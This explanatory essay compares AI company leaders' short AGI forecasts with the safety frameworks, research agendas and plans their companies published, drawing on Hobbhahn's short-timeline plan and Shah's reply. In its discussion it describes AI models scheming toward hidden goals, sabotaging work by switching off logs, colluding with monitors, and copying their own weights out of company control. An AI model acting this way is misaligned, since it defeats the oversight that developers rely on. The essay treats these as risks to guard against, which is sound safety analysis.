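# AI executives' short AGI forecasts and the safety plans their companies published

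## What the executives predicted, and what counts as a safety plan

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. In 2024 and 2025, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies trying to build it, said publicly that it could arrive between 2026 and 2030. These companies have also warned that AGI could do great harm, either because people misuse it or because it pursues goals its developers never intended. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it.

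Critics in 2025 therefore argued that a company expecting AGI within a few years owes the public a safety plan that fits that timeline, and that none of the three had published one. Judging this criticism requires distinguishing predicted dates from goals, and safety plans from other safety publications, which can run to hundreds of pages.

### What the three companies said

When an executive gives a year for AGI, it may be a forecast of what they expect to happen, a target for when the company is trying to build it, or a claim that AGI by then can't be ruled out. If the year passes without AGI, an executive who only called it possible has nothing to retract, but one who forecast it has to explain why the forecast was wrong. A company that set a target has missed it, though it may have said from the start that it probably would.

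Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its forecast dates several times. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the first in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on the good that AI could do. He returned to the subject in a statement that Anthropic published after the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent policy recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and put a summary of them on its website.

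Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote about AGI in a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*, and named a date in a Bloomberg interview that Time reported the same month. On 28 October 2025, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced two research goals on a livestream. Altman repeated the goals the next day in a post on X, which Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out the written position of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave his own odds in 2025, and a moderator raised them with him again at Davos in January 2026, in a session that the World Economic Forum transcribed.

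In order of date, the main statements ran as follows.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Hedge | System meant | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, essay | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | There are "ways it could take much longer" | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields; works alone for days or weeks | Possibility claim |
| January 2025 | Altman, blog post | "confident we know how to build AGI" | No date given | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | Claim of know-how |
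| January 2025 | Altman to Bloomberg, in Time | AGI arrives during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029 | "probably" | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Forecast |
| February 2025 | Amodei, statement from Anthropic | 2026 or 2027, and no later than 2030 | "Possibly" for the early dates, "almost certainly" for the last | Powerful AI | Possibility claim with a forecast attached |
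| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027"; "will be built during this Administration" | "could" for the first claim, none for the second | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Possibility claim and forecast |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, web summary | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | "we expect" | As in the submission | Forecast |
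| April 2025 | Shah and colleagues | "plausible" by 2030 | "highly uncertain" | Matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Possibility claim |
| 2025 | Hassabis, restated in the World Economic Forum transcript | 50% chance by the end of the decade | The odds themselves | Shows all the cognitive capabilities humans have | Forecast |
| October 2025 | Altman, post in Kellogg | Automated research intern by September 2026; "true automated" AI researcher by March 2028 | "We may totally fail at this goal" | Carries out research projects with limited human supervision | Target |

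Anthropic named the earliest dates and changed its wording the most. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", which he defined as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use everything available to a person working at a computer, with more skill than the most capable humans. It completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body but can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, working separately or together, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He discussed the date in only one sentence of the essay, then set timing aside and assumed an early arrival so that he could discuss what would follow.

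Four months later, in the Paris statement, Amodei added an outer limit of 2030. This is a much bolder claim than "possibly by 2026" because it can turn out to be false. Anthropic made both a firm claim and a hedged one in its White House submission. It stated without qualification on the first page that the technology would exist before the end of the presidential term, then wrote on the second that it "could" emerge from late 2026. Anthropic dropped the "could" in the web summary, writing that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It credited this expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had called the date only possible. This may just be loose summarising, but Anthropic published it under its own name, so it is correct to quote it as the company's forecast.

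The submission also sets a slightly lower bar for the predicted system than the essay did. The essay described a system "smarter than" a Nobel Prize winner, while the submission describes one "matching or exceeding" that level. The submission also leaves the millions of fast copies out of its list of properties, though it keeps the comparison to a country of geniuses.

Amodei has continued to make both hedged and confident forecasts. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away but might also be "considerably further out". At Davos the same month, he said that it could easily take a few years but that he found it very hard to see how it could take longer, according to the World Economic Forum transcript.

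OpenAI's most quoted sentence, by contrast, has no date. In *Reflections*, Altman expressed confidence about knowing how to build AGI but, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out, gave no timeline. The only dated sentence in that passage is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which he thought "may" join the workforce in 2025. His AGI forecast is in the Bloomberg interview. It has the same deadline as Anthropic's "during this Administration", but he qualified it with "probably", which Anthropic did not.

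The two companies did not have the same system in mind, however. OpenAI usually defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. VentureBeat cites another OpenAI definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Time describes a third, from OpenAI's undisclosed agreement with its investor Microsoft. Under that agreement, AGI reportedly arrives when a system can earn the maximum profit to which the earliest investors are entitled, which was $100 billion at the time, and OpenAI's board has the discretion to declare it. A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term".

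Time reported that in December 2024 Altman guessed AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". He thought the world would go on in mostly the same way, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would come long after AGI. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, quoted his September 2024 remark that superintelligence was "possible" on that timescale. Two thousand days from then runs to early 2030, and three thousand to late 2032. Amodei's country of geniuses looks much more like Altman's superintelligence than like Altman's AGI. If so, their forecasts are several years further apart than their AGI dates suggest.

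By October 2025 Altman had more or less given up on the term "AGI". Asked when AGI would happen, he said the word had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process over a number of years, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He offered the March 2028 goal instead. "Target" is the fair label for it, because his confidence in it is hard to determine. He called both dates "plausible" on the livestream, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, but the next day's post described them as "internal goals" that OpenAI might miss altogether.

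OpenAI's target was narrower than AGI, since an automated researcher would cover only one profession. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Pachocki described a tool that forms hypotheses, runs experiments and writes up the results with limited human supervision. The same article says the intern was to handle end-to-end packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the company had met the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The target matters for safety because AI systems would be doing a growing share of the research that produces their more capable successors, a process known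 as recursive self-improvement.

Google DeepMind made the least committal forecast. Shah and colleagues wrote that they were highly uncertain about timelines and found it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030. They cited a 2022 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Someone who believed only that 15% figure could still call arrival by 2030 plausible. They also cited a 2023 survey in which AI researchers, taken together, gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. As evidence for shorter timelines, they cited a forecasting site whose users gave an 80% chance that by 2029 an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, which tests whether judges can tell an AI from a human. Because powerful AI might arrive by 2030, Shah and colleagues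 concentrated on safeguards that a company could quickly add to its present methods and left slower, more fundamental research out of scope.

The paper also sets a fairly high bar. It concerns what Google DeepMind calls Exceptional AGI, a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post that announced the paper, sets a lower bar and gives an even vaguer date. It defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks and says that it "could be here within the coming years".

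Hassabis was more definite than his company. The Decoder reported his estimate that early AGI systems could emerge within five to ten years. Lockwood, who keeps a dated list of such predictions, records him as expecting AGI to start to emerge between 2030 and 2035. His estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade is at the early end of that range. At Davos he said his timeline was roughly unchanged. Later in 2026, in an Axios interview that Parekh quotes in *AI*, he still expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible.

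Amodei was almost certain that powerful AI would arrive by around 2030. Altman thought AGI would probably arrive a year or so earlier, though he set a lower bar for it. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance by around 2030, and his company's paper described that only as plausible. All of these timelines were much shorter than those of AI researchers generally. Time noted that respondents to the largest survey of AI researchers until then collectively put a 10% chance on AI outperforming humans at most tasks by 2027.

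News coverage often blurred the differences between possibility claims, targets and forecasts. Nolan's (2025) headline, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, turned a possibility claim into a forecast. Bellan's (2025), *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, did the same to a target, and The Information called OpenAI's two dates a "very specific prediction". Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* was more careful and kept the word "plausibly". Anyone who wants to hold a company to its date needs to check the original wording first.

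### Four kinds of safety document

One type of document is the research agenda, which sets out safety problems and lines of work on them without committing to finish by any date or capability level. Shah and colleagues describe their paper this way, and as "a roadmap rather than a solution". Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, similarly told Axios that the paper did not offer something a developer could do and then "be fine".

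A safety framework is a company policy that ties dangerous levels of capability to required safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are examples. Shah and colleagues explain how the approach works for misuse. The company first works out how someone could cause severe harm with a model, for instance by attacking critical infrastructure. It then builds test tasks that stand in for the dangerous skill, picks a score as the threshold, and runs the tests on its models. If a model scores below the threshold, the company can argue that the model lacks the skill and needs no special protection. Once a model scores above it, whatever the year, the company has to tighten security around the model and restrict what users can get from it.

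Shah and colleagues describe a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe". It covers a particular system in a particular use, so a company can complete one only when it has a system to test. The simplest argument is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues thought this argument suited the models of the time but might soon stop applying. A developer would then have to argue that it would notice harmful behaviour and stop it in time, that training had given the model the right goals, or that researchers understood the model's inner workings well enough to vouch for it. Shah and colleagues considered the last of these far out of reach.

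"Safety plan" has no standard definition. The useful definition for comparing a document with a predicted date is a statement of what must be in place before a given capability arrives, when it must be ready, who is responsible, and what happens if it isn't ready.

The same safeguard can appear in all four. Suppose a company lets AI agents write code on its own computers and wants a monitor, a second model that reads what the agents do and alerts a person when one tries something forbidden, such as switching off the logs. Shah and colleagues favour a layered version, in which a model that costs little to run checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a stronger model that costs more. An imaginary company might describe its monitor in these ways, where "red team" means staff who play the attacker.

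| Document | How the monitor would appear |
|---|---|
| Research agenda | We are studying how well a weaker model can monitor a stronger one, and whether the two might collude. We do not yet know. |
| Safety framework | If a model passes our test of autonomous research skill, we will not run it on our own systems without a monitor. |
| Safety case | This model is acceptably safe for writing code on our systems. Our red team staged 200 acts of sabotage and the monitor caught 196. The other four could not have spread beyond one test machine. |
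| Safety plan | We aim to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By September 2027 the security team must have a monitor that catches 99% of staged sabotage, and an outside auditor must confirm the result. Until then we will not switch the researcher on. |

The framework entry does commit the company to not running the model unprotected. But its wording would be the same whether the company expected that model next spring or in 2040, and it doesn't specify who will build the monitor or how good the monitor has to be. The safety case has the strictest standard of evidence, but it doesn't commit the company to anything about the next model. Only the plan lets an outsider check in October 2027 whether the company is on schedule.

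Documents rarely keep to one type. The Google DeepMind paper is a research agenda that also explains a framework and sketches several safety cases. It touches on planning once, when Shah and colleagues note that a developer can time its safeguards by forecasting when a model will cross each threshold. This requires estimating the date of each threshold and how long each safeguard takes to build. The developer would have most of a safety plan if it wrote down those estimates together, named a person responsible for each item, and set a rule for what happens if a safeguard is late.

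## The argument that a short forecast obliges a company to publish a plan

### A challenge without dates

The demand for published plans is older than the forecasts. In 2022 OpenAI's blog post "Our approach to alignment research" explained how the company meant to align its future systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AGI could wipe out humanity, disagreed with the approach. They described it as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. But they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it, and their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote a post on their behalf to say so.

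In the same post, Yudkowsky and Soares challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to draw up and publish their own plans, leaving the sensitive parts vague. The plans could branch on crucial questions that the companies could not yet answer. Yudkowsky had the impression, for which he gave no evidence, that neither company had a secret plan, good or bad. One commenter would have been very surprised if either company had done so little strategic thinking, but less surprised if neither had a clear written document. Bensinger offered to publicise any reply from the companies' staff, especially one that proved MIRI wrong.

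Yudkowsky and Soares valued plans because writing one forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, even though they did not expect events to follow anyone's plan. The company's staff can then see where assumptions conflict and, when one turns out to be false, work out what else has to change. Outsiders can help with this, and companies may even compete to have the most sensible plan. Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that a company might leave out details that would help others build AGI, but they wanted something more concrete than a promise to be very careful once AGI existed.

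None of this depends on when AGI arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares could have put the same challenge to a company that expected AGI in 2060.

### Hobbhahn's short timeline

Marius Hobbhahn added dates to the argument in *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), posted in the first days of January 2025. He runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but the post gave only his personal opinion. He imagined an AI company telling him that it fully believed it would build AGI by 2027 and would carry out whatever plan he gave it, as long as the plan delayed the company by no more than three months. He wanted to have the best possible answer ready, but thought the suggestions he could offer were nowhere near good enough.

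Hobbhahn's timeline was broadly the one that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had defended for years. Hobbhahn gave it as his median, meaning he thought AI was about as likely to progress faster than this as slower.

| Year | What Hobbhahn expected |
|---|---|
| 2024 | AI does machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, and tasks of 2 to 4 hours if developers work hard to get the best out of it |
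| 2025 | AI reliably does tasks of 2 to 4 hours and sometimes produces modest research, such as a workshop paper |
| 2026 | AI reliably does 8-hour tasks and sometimes produces original research good enough for a top conference |
| 2027 | An AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of ability |
| 2028 | AI companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers, and AI can do roughly every knowledge job |
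| 2029 | Robotics has improved greatly, and AI can do more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024 |
| 2030 | Billions of AIs with superhuman general abilities work throughout society, including in politics and the military |

Hobbhahn equated the 2028 stage with Amodei's "country of geniuses". OpenAI has since set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, slightly later than Hobbhahn's entry for 2027. His entry for 2026 looks about right so far, given the AI research intern that OpenAI reported that September.

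His case for these dates was partly technical. AI had improved faster than most people expected since GPT-2 in 2019, and he saw no fundamental obstacle left. He expected the existing approach to be enough to automate the work of top researchers, with a very large training run, extensive further training, and software that lets the model act as an agent. He acknowledged the counterargument that a hardware shortage could slow AI's improvement of itself, but thought better software might make up for it.

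The rest of Hobbhahn's case was testimony. He wrote that several AI companies had repeatedly said they expected roughly this timeline. He granted that they had some incentive to exaggerate, but said they also learned of advances before anyone else. Former employees such as Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage had less reason to exaggerate, he added, and still argued for short timelines.

Hobbhahn's description fits what the companies said over the following year better than what they had said when he wrote it. Of the main statements in the previous section's table, only Amodei's October 2024 essay came before Hobbhahn's post, and in it Amodei called 2026 possible rather than likely. Anthropic did not make its firmer forecasts until February and March 2025.

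He argued that even people with longer timelines should treat his as a plausible scenario, "e.g. >10% likely", and that there should therefore be a plan. He did not derive the 10% figure. The usual argument for such a low threshold is that people insure their houses against fires they think far less than 10% likely, because the loss would be enormous and the premium is small by comparison.

With a threshold this low, saying only that AGI "could" arrive does not exempt a company from the argument. Google DeepMind's paper called powerful AI by 2030 plausible, and the most cautious estimate it cited for that date was 15%. That date is later than Hobbhahn's 2027, but the timeline is still short and the probability is above 10%.

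### What he thought a plan had to achieve

Hobbhahn expected catastrophe by default unless two conditions were met. The first was security for a model's weights, the numbers a developer gets by training it. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. By the time an AI could replace a top researcher, he wanted companies to reach at least level 4 on a five-level security scale published by RAND, a research organisation. Otherwise a thief could take the model, or the model could copy itself out of the company's control, and nobody could guarantee that the company's other safeguards were still in use.

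The other condition was that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, must not be successfully scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Hobbhahn expected a company to use this AI for safety research, possibly fitting a century of human work into less than a year, and then to rely on the results when it built the next model. If the AI were scheming, the company could not trust the research behind that model.

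He made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about everything else: no breakthrough in alignment, no major treaty or law, no fundamentally new kind of AI, and nobody willing to stop racing. One commenter pointed out that these assumptions left out most of the ways to involve governments.

He then sorted his measures into two layers. The first contained those he thought absolutely necessary. Developers should ensure that the reasoning models write out before acting stays readable and honest, and should monitor both the reasoning and the actions. They should also have controls that work even if a model is scheming, a much better understanding of why models scheme, tests of whether all this works, and strong security. The second layer contained improvements to existing alignment training, more fundamental research, more openness about how companies reason about safety, and a company culture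 that puts safety first. He compared the whole list to fitting a car with brakes before considering seatbelts or airbags.

The date affects both the security work and the research priorities on this list. Some of the security that a company will need when it automates its own research could take several years to build. It doesn't feel urgent before that point, so Hobbhahn thought it would exist only if a company started early. He also thought a company probably couldn't do everything recommended for level 5, the top of the scale, within two or three years. He put fundamental research in the second layer because he thought working out the fundamentals first was too risky with so little time. A company that expected AGI in twenty years could sensibly put that research first.

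Two of Hobbhahn's readers disagreed about how far Google had to go. The first inferred from Google's own safety framework that its security was below level 3, which would put it about two levels short of Hobbhahn's condition with perhaps three years left. The second, who had worked at Google for about four years, thought this underestimated how thoroughly the company applied ordinary security measures. A published schedule would have shown both readers what level of security Google thought it needed and by when, though it would not have settled how secure Google already was.

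Hobbhahn acknowledged weaknesses in his sketch. He had not said how much risk a company should accept, and he had combined safeguards without evidence that they would fail independently. He also noticed an inconsistency, since a company that refused to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay extra for models with readable reasoning. He thought each heading could be a 50-page report.

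The sketch is also not a safety plan as defined in the previous section. It lists what has to be in place and roughly when, but it doesn't name the people responsible or include a rule for what happens if a safeguard is late. An outsider could hardly add these, since only the company can assign its own staff or promise to delay its own model.

### The argument, premise by premise

Hobbhahn did not set his argument out formally. The strongest version, which adds some steps that he left implicit, goes like this.

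1. **Factual:** The company says, and believes, that there is a substantial chance of AGI within about five years.
2. **Factual:** It also says, and believes, that AGI could do catastrophic harm if adequate safeguards are not ready when it arrives.
3. **Factual:** Some of these safeguards take years to build, and the company is unlikely to have them ready unless it decides in advance what it needs and by when.
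4. **Moral:** Anyone building something that they believe could do catastrophic harm must prepare for it by the date when they believe it could arrive.
5. **Moral:** The people at risk are entitled to see enough of these preparations to judge them.

**Conclusion:** The company owes the public a safety plan that fits its own dates.

Critics add the factual premise that the company has published no such plan, and conclude that it is failing in its duty. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reached a similar conclusion in 2025.

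This version does not require AGI to be close. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away can accept every premise, because the first two concern only what the company believes. A lorry driver who is convinced the brakes are about to fail should not set off down a mountain, even if the brakes are fine. The argument does require the company to be sincere, because the first premise is false if its forecasts are only marketing.

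Hobbhahn also used the companies' forecasts as evidence that AGI might be close, and the urgency of the argument depends on this use. A company's behaviour can be inconsistent with its forecast even if the forecast is worthless as a prediction. But if AGI is decades away, a missing plan does little harm for now, and the rest of the world has much less reason to care about the inconsistency.

The duty to prepare is probably the easier of the two moral premises to accept. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, illustrated it in April 2025 when he discussed Google DeepMind's paper in his newsletter (Clark (2025), *Import AI 407*). He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that it was studying the "car as an adversary". In his example, Ford explains that it can't rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds of people, and calls this "a long-term research challenge". Clark wrote that all the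 leading AI companies, not just Google DeepMind, faced the same underlying problem, but he did not call for a dated plan.

The date still matters a great deal in his example. If Ford expected such cars in fifty years, calling the problem a long-term research challenge would be a fairly reasonable answer. If it hoped to sell them in three years, people would want to know what it was going to do before then.

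The premise about lead times is the most disputable of the factual premises. Hobbhahn's security example supports it well, because a company cannot quickly rebuild its data centres or change how its staff work. The premise is less obvious for research, where a company may learn more from its next model than it could have worked out beforehand. A company could accept both moral premises and still say that settling the details early would waste effort.

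Whether a company has published a plan also depends on what "plan" means. Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper, later wrote that he almost never calls the paper a plan. In his view, people in AI safety have given the word a new meaning that makes it useless. Outside that community, he wrote, nobody expects a plan to estimate how likely its steps are to fail. He doubted that even the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, dealt at length with the possibility that a deadlocked United Nations could not carry out inspections. Shah would call it misleading, but not wrong, to say that Google DeepMind has no plan.

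It is fair to complain that the word "plan" is used loosely, but critics do not have to demand failure estimates. A safety plan needs deadlines and named people, which are common in ordinary project management. The critics' charge is fair as long as they say this is what they mean by a plan.

### Having a plan, dating it and publishing it

People who say that AI companies "have no plan" may mean that a company has not planned, that its plan does not fit its forecasts, or that it has not published its plan. A company can have one of these failings without the others. OpenAI's 2022 post was public, but the praise for it was not about dates. A company might have a detailed internal schedule for 2027 and publish none of it, or publish a careful plan for AGI in 2040 while its chief executive talks about AGI in 2027.

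A company should have a plan mainly for its own benefit. The advantages Bensinger described, such as finding contradictions among the company's assumptions, would exist even if no outsider read the plan. Lacking a plan is also the hardest failing for outsiders to prove, because a company that has published none may still have one internally. Yudkowsky's impression in 2022 was therefore a much bolder claim than critics usually need to make.

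The plan should fit the company's stated dates because safeguards take time to build. When a company has given several dates, as Anthropic has, the early ones matter most. A safeguard that is ready in 2027 will still be useful if powerful AI arrives in 2030, provided the technology hasn't changed too much, but one that is ready in 2030 will be too late if powerful AI arrives in 2027. Even if a company's safety framework fits any date, it specifies only when a safeguard is due, not whether anyone can build it by then. If the safeguard isn't ready, the company has to hold the model back or break its promise, and with a schedule it would have seen that choice coming earlier.

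Publishing a plan needs separate reasons, and Hobbhahn gave two. The practical reason was that governments, academics and civil society could criticise a published plan and improve it. The moral reason was that AGI would affect almost everyone, so they should be able to understand why they should or shouldn't expect it to be safe. He exempted secret information and ranked the general public last among the audiences for a plan. He thought companies' safety frameworks had been a good start but lacked detail, and that even a company worried about its public image could publish much more.

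The practical reason does not strictly require publication, since a company could get good criticism by showing its plan to a few outside experts under a confidentiality agreement. The case for telling the public therefore relies mostly on the moral reason. Yudkowsky and Soares had asked companies to have plans and publish them. Hobbhahn asked for the same and added that the plans should suit a world in which AGI was only two or three years away.

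### Shah's objection

Shah was also one of the first to criticise Hobbhahn's post. He commented that he broadly liked the plan and that it was reasonably close to what he would have imagined himself, but he objected to "an unwarranted amount of doom mentality". Hobbhahn had written that any plan without the whole first layer would very likely end in catastrophe.

Shah tested this with the example of a company that keeps its model's reasoning readable and honest and monitors it for signs of trouble, but has no second line of defence. Taken literally, Hobbhahn's claim meant that this company would very likely suffer a catastrophe. Shah thought these measures alone would very likely prevent successful scheming by the first AI that speeds up alignment research. He also found it hard to see how anyone could consistently believe Hobbhahn's claim without believing that Hobbhahn's full plan would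 very likely fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is scheming, monitoring stops it 95% of the time, and a backup stops half of the attempts that monitoring misses. The model succeeds 5% of the time without the backup and 2.5% of the time with it. Leaving out the backup doubles the risk, but the model is still unlikely to succeed. For the model to succeed 90% of the time without the backup, monitoring would have to work only 10% of the time, and with the same backup the model would still succeed 45% of the time. A much better backup would lower that figure, but then nearly all the protection would come from the backup.

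Shah raised the same doubt about security, since things might go well without level 4 "even if just by luck". He still thought these measures could be worth taking because they reduced the risk, even if none was strictly necessary.

Hobbhahn conceded the point. He replied that it would be more accurate to say that leaving out a measure "clearly exceeds the risk threshold I'm willing to take", and he put that threshold well below certain catastrophe. He also thought it was clearly more risk than humanity should take. For example, if a powerful AI had a 5% chance of successfully deceiving its developers, to use an invented number, the deception would be unlikely but the risk could still be far too high.

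This makes the argument easier to defend, because it no longer requires believing that disaster is likely. It also moves some of the disagreement from facts to values. Two people who agree that a safeguard would cut the risk from 5% to 2.5% may still disagree about whether a company must delay its model to build it. Hobbhahn never gave a figure for his threshold, and he had already listed the missing "safety budget" among his sketch's faults. A company that wrote a plan would face the same question, and the public may have more reason to want to see its answer than any other part of the plan.

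### Who took the argument up in 2025

Hobbhahn's post circulated quickly among people who work on AI safety. Within six weeks, it had been linked in a post on the technical safety research that Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the field, wanted to pay for, though the link didn't necessarily mean endorsement.

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who had worked in cognitive neuroscience, took up the argument most directly in a comment on Hobbhahn's post. He wrote that the arguments for short and long timelines were both speculative, so either was possible and a plan for short ones was urgent. He also thought that Hobbhahn had said too little about alignment itself. Controls on a scheming model work only until they fail, and monitoring helps only if a company stops using a model after catching it scheming, which Herd feared a company under competitive pressure might not do.

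By July 2025 Herd was arguing that the field did have a plan of sorts. Researchers would study current models, use governance and control to gain time, and make a proper plan when AGI was closer and they knew what kind of system they had to align. He thought this was perfectly reasonable unless timelines were short, in which case it was already time to make the proper plan.

Herd was by then advising Peter Gebauer, a research manager in AI governance. That month Gebauer proposed a prize competition in *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans* (Gebauer, 2025). Hobbhahn had suggested such a prize in his post. Entrants were to assume that AGI might be two to four years away and that no major safety breakthrough would come first. Gebauer wanted concrete entries that would ideally include sample timelines, team structures and estimated costs, and separate essential measures from desirable ones. Entrants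 also had to identify the weakest points of their plans. Gebauer needed at least $50,000 to $75,000, including a first prize of $10,000 to $14,000, and had raised nothing when he posted the proposal. He hoped to close submissions in late October.

On the contest's Manifund funding page, *contest for better short timeline agi safety plans*, Gebauer named two "strong plans" for entrants to build on. They were a MIRI research agenda on governance and Google DeepMind's paper, which its lead author prefers not to call a plan. Gebauer considered the DeepMind paper the most thorough treatment of the technical side, but he described comprehensive plans as "underspecified". A research agenda leaves out much of what he asked entrants for, such as a timeline with costs and a team structure.

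His contest was open to anyone with a good idea, whereas Hobbhahn had mainly wanted the companies to publish. A winning entry might have given a company a better plan to adopt, but it could not have committed the company to anything. Outsiders kept proposing plans anyway. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published their own proposal for getting through the transition to advanced AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presented to a wider audience.

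## What the companies published, set against their own dates

Critics who make the mismatch argument add that no company has published a safety plan that fits its own AGI timeline. That was true in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks and research agendas, some of them long and careful, but no such plan. Anthropic began publishing dated safety goals in February 2026, so the claim now needs qualifying in its case.

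The Future of Life Institute reviewed most of the earlier documents in November 2025, and many entries in the table follow its summaries. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's policy.

| Document | Date or capability level | What must be ready | Who decides | If it isn't ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) | Neither | Nothing specific; six areas of research | Not stated | If alignment looks impossible, warn the world |
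| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Capability levels | Protections for each level | Responsible Scaling Officer, with board oversight | Don't train or deploy the model |
| Amodei, "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025) | 2027 | Tools that "reliably detect most model problems" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bowman, "Putting up Bumpers" (2025) | No date | Overlapping checks for misalignment | Not stated | Not stated |
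| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 and Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) | Both | Listed goals with target dates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; nobody named for each goal | Report the miss and revise the goal |
| Anthropic, Risk Report (August 2026) | Models in use in mid-July 2026 | Protections already in place | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Explain whether the benefits justify the risk |
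| OpenAI, "How we think about safety and alignment" (2025) | Neither | Nothing specific; five principles | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Capability levels | Protections for each level | Leadership, which can overrule a Safety Advisory Group | Pause development or deployment |
| Altman, post on X (October 2025) | September 2026 and March 2028, for the AI only | Five undated "layers" of safety | Not stated | Not stated |
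| Google DeepMind, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (April 2025) | 2030, as a plausible arrival date | Undated outline of safeguards | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (version 2.0, updated September 2025) | Capability levels | Protections for each level | Unclear who can stop a release | Pause development or deployment |

In 2025, the documents under which a company might hold back a model had no dates, and companies stated no consequences for missing the dates they published elsewhere. Outsiders could find out what Anthropic would do if a model proved dangerous and when Amodei hoped to have better tools for checking models, but not whether the tools would be ready in time for such a model.

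### Anthropic up to the end of 2025

In its 2023 paper "Core Views on AI Safety", Anthropic described an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic future, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. Yudkowsky and Soares had asked for this kind of branching the year before. The paper also listed six areas of research, including interpretability (working out what is going on inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people can't easily check). It gave no schedule, but Anthropic had not yet published the forecasts that would make one necessary.

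The company's safety framework was much stricter. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In March 2025, the same month it told the White House to expect powerful AI by early 2027, Anthropic had split its threshold for AI research ability in two. A model would reach the lower level when it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper level when it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic also gave more detail on the safeguards each level would require.

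Anthropic had done more to answer its critics than they usually acknowledge. It had defined a capability level close to the system it was forecasting, with safeguards for that level and a rule for holding the model back. In October 2024 it also published a long description of the protections it was building for the next stage, including four layers of defence against misuse. In the same update it admitted several lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days late. But it called the description non-binding and did not say when the protections would be ready.

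In Version 2.2, Anthropic also changed a footnote so that its security standard for the next stage no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who turn against the company. It called this a minor revision, though insiders are an obvious route for stealing a model's weights. Anthropic made the change two months after forecasting extremely valuable weights within two years.

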